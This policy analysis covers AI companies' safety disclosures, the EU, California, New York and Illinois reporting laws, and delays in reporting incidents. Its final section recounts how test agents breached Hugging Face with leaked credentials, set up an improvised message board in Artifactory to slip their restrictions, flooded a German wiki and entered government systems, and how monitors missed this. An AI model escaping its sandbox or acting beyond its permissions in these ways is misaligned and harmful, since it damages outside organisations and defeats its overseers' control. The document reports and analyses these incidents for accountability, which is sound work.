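The public promises led to several disputes in 2025, mostly about documents released after the models they described. The dates below come from company announcements and press reports.

| Missing document | Model released, or document due | Document published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card for deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | Late |
| Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | Late |
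| OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | Too vague to judge |
| xAI's revised safety framework | 10 May | 20 August | Deadline broken |
| xAI's model card for Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | Too vague to judge |

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month and published its system card 23 days later, when it extended the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI warned that before safeguards, such models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (as quoted by METR).

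OpenAI replied in the card that it had run its safety tests before the first launch. If so, it could have published the results then. The delay probably didn't endanger anyone, because OpenAI judged that the model was still below its "High" threshold. But for three weeks, outside biosecurity experts couldn't know how close to that threshold OpenAI thought the model was.

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March and to free users within days. In early April, the company told TechCrunch that it had tested the model internally but hadn't published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, and experts complained that it left out important safety results. Google's later technical report contained information that defenders could have used at launch. It said that the model had crossed an early-warning level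 for help with cyberattacks, meaning that a successor might reach the actual capability threshold within months.

In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which government agencies and other outsiders had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

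It is fairest to call Google's report late. The letter's accusation goes slightly too far, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a model. But Google's defence is weak, because the White House commitments, which it also signed, cover "public releases" and make no exception for experimental ones. A model that anyone with a free account can use is public in any ordinary sense. If experimental models were exempt, a company could put off its reports indefinitely by giving every new model that label.

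OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1, with a spokesperson telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, for which the company had published a card. OpenAI also launched a web page with some safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page covered subjects such as jailbreaks and harmful content, but not dangerous capabilities.

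Whether OpenAI had to publish more depends on how one reads the scope of the White House commitments. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, which the July 2023 text named as an example of the frontier. But if the frontier moves as companies release better models, GPT-4.1 was behind it. OpenAI's reading is plausible and saves effort on minor models, but it also lets a company decide that a model is unimportant before outsiders have seen the tests that would show whether it is. OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism with a short notice that gave the main dangerous-capability results or said that an earlier model's results still applied.

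xAI's framework is the simplest case, because the company set its own deadline. On 10 February 2025, at the start of the Paris summit, it published a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development, and said it would release a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the date had passed without any acknowledgement from the company. The revised framework appeared 102 days late.

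xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public, which rivals seldom do. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until six weeks after the release. In those results, Grok 4 scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge.

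xAI's delay looks worse than Google's, but xAI had promised less. It never signed the 2023 White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments don't require a report on each model. The model card was late by its competitors' usual practice, but outsiders can't establish from the wording of xAI's own promises that it broke one.

### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the companies' records more systematically. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence in what 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

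OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. The order at the top means little, because OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, while the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company.

The results on disclosure vary enormously with what the indicator asks for.

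| What a company had to show from its own publications | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 |

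Every company reports its models' abilities, as it would anyway to sell the models. Every company also got credit for belonging to a forum, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show, through their 2024 testing agreements, that they shared non-public information with a government. Other companies may have briefed governments without disclosing it, but they would not have received credit for doing so.

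The 53.3% figure is therefore not the share of promises kept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments obliges companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company can protect its weights well without disclosing how. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The results it describes for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Some high scores are equally uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because their models don't produce any.

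Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of transparency about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall could come from changes to the indicators and the companies covered, so it may overstate how much more secretive developers became. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

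IBM's results show how much the choice of indicators matters. IBM led the transparency index by a wide margin, but Wang and colleagues gave it only an average score, and it isn't on METR's list of companies that published the safety framework they promised at Seoul. A reader interested in training data would call IBM the most open developer in the industry, but would have found much less about how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

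All these measures mainly record whether a company has published something on a subject, not how good the analysis is. An index that looks for a published risk assessment would have given Anthropic credit for its report on automated research, even though METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. xAI's revised framework has a similar weakness. It set a numerical limit for dishonesty, but the limit was loose, requiring only that the model lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of lying under pressure. Grok 4's model card, published the same day, reported a rate of 43%.

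Expert graders can assess quality to some extent. In December 2025, a panel of specialists graded eight developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and none got better than a C+. SaferAI also judged content when it scored companies' frameworks that month. But these graders worked mostly from what the companies had written or told them, so they could still miss a poor test if the company described it persuasively.

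Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the most recent of these projects, avoids that problem by testing the models directly, so a company can't improve its results by writing a longer report. The tests show whether a model's safeguards hold, but not whether the company kept its promises to disclose or what it knows about models it hasn't released. To judge whether a company's own account is honest, somebody has to compare it with the company's internal evidence, as METR tries to do in its reviews.

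### What OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs

On 13 October 2026, Byrne's committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The MPs wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies would accept compulsory independent testing and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) describes a British parliamentary hearing at which representatives of two of the four AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, said voluntary promises were no longer enough. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy in Europe, said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon, his counterpart at OpenAI, was more cautious. He thought some elements should be compulsory, beginning with incident reports, and that relying entirely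 on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's pointed out that Britain already had regulators for particular industries.

The two companies also made what amounts to a new promise. Booth-Smith and Duff Gordon were asked what their companies would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or UK AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and could stop training or release. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* notes that both qualified their answers by saying their companies don't always control a model once it runs on another firm's systems.

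This promise has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. The company decides whether the evidence is convincing, and the public may never learn that an agency gave a warning. UK AISI also has to test a model before it can warn anyone about it, and three weeks earlier it had reportedly been unable to test both companies' latest releases. De Zoete told the committee that the institute does not certify models and can't stop a company from releasing a model the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

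OpenAI did have some evidence that it acts on its own warnings. Duff Gordon told the MPs that the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision was costly and the explanation was fairly candid, but outsiders still didn't have the test results, so they couldn't tell how far the model had fallen short or whether models already on sale had similar faults.

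The committee was not persuaded that companies should keep making such decisions. In a later report, it found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed ten weaknesses, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of any independent check on developers' safety claims. It wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require such checks and delay or prohibit a release.

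The government's immediate response to the growing risks was another request to AI companies for transparency. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wanted developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", and hoped to get other countries to agree to this during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

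## What disclosure does the law require?

The law already requires companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the European Union or California to report on the risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to apply in 2027. The EU system centres on a long private report to a regulator, while the American states rely more on a shorter public one. The British government can still only ask developers to be open.

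### The report that goes to the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the main duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Companies must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

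The details of what to report are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance in other ways. But regulators presume that a company following the Code is also following the Act, which saves it paperwork. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

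The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the market. The company must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide all evaluation results relevant to those risks, explain how it drew out the model's full ability, and compare the scores with human performance where it can.

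Much of this matches what companies should publish about chemical and biological tests under the STREAM standard. The Code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a company can't show only favourable examples. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model gave dangerous help in 10% of its answers, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five random samples contained none of them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a result is worrying.

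The report has to describe the techniques the company plans to use on the model over the next six months, and any new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art. These details would be very useful to competitors, so companies would be reluctant to write them down for publication. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and has to keep it confidential.

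A company must update the report if something, such as an incident or a near miss, seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month. A company that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its main justification.

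The public receives much less. Under the Code, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The company initially judges whether the public needs a summary.

Sending the evidence to one regulator avoids most information hazards, but it leaves very few people able to spot a bad argument. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Even a well-staffed unit may not see everything, because a company can leave out any part of an outside evaluator's report that existing confidentiality agreements prevent it from sharing.

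### The Commission's first requests

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only approach companies informally. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

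The Commission still prefers to begin with private talks it calls "technical compliance dialogues". But on 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. They were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

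The Commission did not name the companies it wrote to. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company that received no request may therefore have been cooperating already, but outsiders can't tell which companies those were.

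Thirty is also well above the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the safety chapter had assumed would have systemic-risk duties. Either the duties now cover more companies than they expected, or some companies received requests because of the Act's wider rules on matters such as copyright. The drafters had warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, which would leave the AI Office with many reports to read.

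### What California makes public

California passed SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explains that disclosure is compulsory because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

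The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company can comply by describing a weak approach and following it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

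A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this is enough.

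This deadline would have settled much of the argument over the late reports of 2025. Google said it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the company gave access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google would have struggled to argue that its paying subscribers were mainly evaluators. The same definition is clearer than Anthropic's policy about early access to a model like Claude Mythos. Such access seems to count as deployment if partners use the model to repair their own software, but not if they are mainly testing it.

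OpenAI would also have had to base its argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" on how much computing the model's training took. Outsiders rarely know that figure, so they would still have had to trust OpenAI's answer. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definition every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who falls under it.

SB 53 has a different rule for models that a company keeps for its own staff. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. For example, the law wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell the public about its unreleased Model 2, though the state might have learned of it.

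The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what companies have to assess. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can find it "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. This seems reasonable for a fact in a textbook, but Bostrom's attention hazard comes from singling out the most dangerous items in a mass of public material. A company could plausibly argue that SB 53 doesn't cover a model whose main contribution is to single out such items, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

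### Redaction under the state laws

SB 53 allows a company to redact a published document only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the removed text for five years. New York and Illinois copied these rules almost word for word.

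The law's list of permitted grounds for redaction is closed, which makes it stricter on paper than Anthropic's policy, which allows open-ended reasons and protects "other confidential business information". A company can't redact a passage because it is embarrassing, or because it is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret. The five-year rule also means that a company can't honestly claim after a disaster that it no longer has the passage it removed.

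Still, a company may seldom need to redact anything, because the transparency report only has to contain summaries. Suppose an 80-page assessment includes a test that went badly. If the company publishes the assessment with that page blacked out, it has to explain the redaction, but if it instead publishes a two-page summary that describes the results as "mixed", it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission, unless the summary is materially misleading. SB 53 also doesn't give state officials a general right to read the text a company has removed, though the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

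### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same public documents. But the framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", and a company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them before they can operate a frontier model in New York.

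The most important difference may be that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act, a power it has not yet used. The office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. Its annual reports, which begin in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's annual report on incidents has a much narrower scope.

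Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

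The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois requires the audit, but its officials are also entitled only to the redacted copy, so they may know less about the evidence than the auditor does. The EU regulator, by contrast, reads the full Model Report.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audits as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. That is true only of the processes a company has promised to follow. The auditor should notice if a company skips a biology test that its framework promises before every release, but has nothing to report if the framework never mentions the test, however useful it would have been. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the company's models are safe or whether its conclusions follow from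 its evidence. METR examined the second question when it criticised Anthropic's report on automated research.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Ownership statements from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has to report | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | As in California | As in California |
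| What they report | Under the Code, a Model Report | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risk | As in California, plus ownership | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
| Who receives it | AI Office in full; public in summary where necessary | Public; internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Public; internal-use summaries go to the Department of Financial Services | Public; internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency management agency |
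| What they may withhold | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; from the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and matters of cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duty | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

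The American penalties are small by comparison. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. None of the three laws applies its main penalty to smaller developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money would have to publish the basic facts about it, but wouldn't face these fines if it didn't.

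### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It said OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk.

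OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework rather than prescribing which safeguards a model needs, so the case depends on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote. If high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards, OpenAI violated its framework and therefore the law. If the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied as long as its judgement about that ability was sound.

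The ambiguity may help OpenAI against only part of the accusation. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely held a plausible reading of its framework could rely on that exception. But the exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant.

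If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the rule, the company had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification, but it had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the rule had always meant. Either way, OpenAI interpreted its promise in the same document that reported how it had kept it. Its admission of ambiguity supports the criticism that outsiders could not have known before the release which safeguards this model was supposed to have. That criticism is narrower than the Midas Project's.

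No court is known to have ruled on the accusation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to say whether a complaint led to an investigation. The public may never learn whether officials rejected the Midas Project's reading, accepted it but thought the breach too minor to pursue, or never examined it.

The dispute does show a benefit of the law. The Midas Project could make its case because it could compare the framework with the safety report, and a large developer can no longer lawfully withhold either. But the dispute may also lead cautious legal departments to advise their companies to promise less, since a precise promise is easier for the attorney general to enforce than a vague one. New York requires detail, which gives its officials some basis to object to vague promises.

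### What companies still decide

The laws most clearly strengthen deadlines and honesty requirements. A large developer that releases a frontier model in California without reporting its risk assessment now breaks the law, whereas in 2025 it would at most have broken a loosely worded promise. A materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk can lead to a fine. The state also receives some information about internal models, which the voluntary commitments largely ignored.

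Companies still choose their own capability thresholds, design their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Officials in the three states can't use these laws to block the release of a model they think is too dangerous. The Commission has more power, since it can examine a model itself and order the company to reduce a risk, but it too starts from the company's own assessment. A company can also meet every state deadline with a summary that leaves out how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, so a low score can be as hard to interpret as one in a voluntary system card.

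### Proposals for a federal law

Congress could replace much of this. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request. Developers that refused could not deploy their systems. The bill would give the federal government evidence that no state now receives, but it would do less to inform the public.

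In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. California may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but only for reporting incidents. Illinois would accept a federal law in place of its whole Act, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A weaker federal law would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place, unless Congress expressly forbade states to require them.

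## How quickly are others told when a company's model causes an incident?

A developer can plan when to publish a system card or a risk report, but not when an incident will happen. In an incident, a model causes unauthorised or harmful effects outside its intended setting, or comes close to causing them. Others may then have to replace stolen passwords or investigate a false police report, and they may not learn the cause until the developer contacts them, which in 2026 often took months.

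### The delays of 2026

The table lists the main cases with usable dates. Where only the month or season is known, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Notice to others | Days from event to company's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public by 21 July | 11 |
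| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | Australian government on 10 September | 72–101 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Before September | Outside researchers published on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | 97–188 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Public on 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest |
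| An Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | By early October | Public by 9 October | 123–161 for those filed in May |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Police in early October | 62–100 |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own account of the attack that METR investigated. On 10 July, an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything and five days before it publicly admitted its part.

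All the Anthropic cases happened during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the breaches took place in misconfigured evaluations. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications began with a practice form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, perhaps before it told the public, so the government may have learned of them sooner than the table suggests.

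Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Any incidents still undisclosed would make the overall record worse.

### Why notice came late

In the Hugging Face case, nine of the eleven days passed before the first OpenAI security alert. OpenAI then acted fast, taking one day to connect the alert to Hugging Face and another to announce the incident.

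But OpenAI had missed much earlier signs. On 12 May, an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test environments. By late May, agents were using the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. But when the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July, the people leading the security response didn't know about the message board or appreciate what it meant. They removed exposed credentials, had the service rebuilt, and let the hacking tests resume.

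By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about one of the flaws the agents had exploited. OpenAI seems to have had a working routine for reporting software flaws but no comparable one for reporting agents that were bypassing their restrictions. If the team's observations had reached the right people in late May, OpenAI would have had about six weeks to act before the attack.

OpenAI also wasn't using its main monitoring system on these tests. The system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring during the investigation. Still, prompt notice could only have limited the damage from an intrusion that better detection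 could have prevented.

The false police tip is a purer case of slow detection. Anthropic found it in late September, about two months after the model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police within days or a couple of weeks at most. The police still complained about the whole delay, and it makes little difference to them whether Anthropic was slow to discover the tip or slow to report it.

Part of the Medicare delay arose because OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective search. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, using AI to flag material for people to examine. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that this review uncovered the Australian breach in August. The agent had gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on the portal in June.

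A huge log search can excuse the wait until August, but not the further 10 to 40 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. The company may have been unsure exactly what the agent had opened, but it could have said so in a short message and sent the details later. When it did write, it emailed a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, accepted that the company "should have been a lot faster".

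SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI officials already knew about the episode and had chosen not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting carried in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before.

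That explanation is reasonable if disclosure is only meant to protect a victim, since hardly anyone was using the wiki, but it is weaker if disclosure is also meant to warn other developers. Thousands of unsanctioned posts on a stranger's website are a sign that controls aren't working, and other companies could have checked their own agents for similar behaviour. A behaviour that keeps recurring after a company has reported it is arguably more worrying than a new one.

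OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI on 18 September, observes that the public learned of recent incidents across the industry from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required companies to report incidents, but the public did not learn of these incidents through those requirements.

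### Early notice or a full account?

Lehane said that when OpenAI finds an incident, some governments want "a really deep analysis" before the company approaches them, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does.

OpenAI published both an early statement and a full technical report on the incident affecting Hugging Face. The statement, on 21 July, gave preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened", as quoted by Common Dreams, and the report followed 36 days later. The statement was incomplete. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that more outside organisations and services were affected, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). That seems a minor drawback, given that Hugging Face could start working with OpenAI in July. Its chief executive said he was grateful for the collaboration.

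A company that waits to publish may still have to revise its account. In September, OpenAI updated its August report to say that the agents' improvised message board had not involved exploiting any vulnerability.

Early notice can waste people's time on false alarms. Suppose a search of old logs turns up 20 possible intrusions, of which five are real. If the company writes to all 20 organisations at once, 15 will look for a break-in that never happened. If it takes a month to confirm the cases first, five organisations may go that month with stolen passwords still working. False alarms are probably better than delay when the organisations can act straight away, for example by replacing their passwords. Waiting does less harm when there is nothing left to protect.

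How quickly others are told also depends on who they are. An affected organisation can often act on a two-line warning, but the general public usually can't, and an early public statement might reveal a weakness to other attackers before anyone has repaired it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder therefore tells the software's owner first, and Lehane said AI incidents needed similar norms. In its continuing review of old logs, OpenAI names affected organisations publicly only if they agree, and otherwise publishes a general account.

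Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the email to a public mailbox, and told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Neither country asked for a deep analysis before being told of an incident.

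Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. This leaves OpenAI to decide when it is confident. Had it made the same promise before the Medicare breach, it could have taken several weeks to become confident and still kept its promise. A deadline that starts with a credible suspicion would leave less room for delay, though it would produce more false alarms.

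OpenAI is now working with the Australian government on formal reporting protocols. Even a named contact and a phone number would have helped in September.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 5 September, the day it confirmed the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on past cases.

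OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting, but that document is tied to what the law covers. The September framework is voluntary and covers misalignment more broadly.

Any employee can flag a case and ask OpenAI to publish it. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the timetable:

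| Type of case | OpenAI's target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose with little further work | Six business days |
| Needs a minor technical investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, possibly with outsiders to notify | None |

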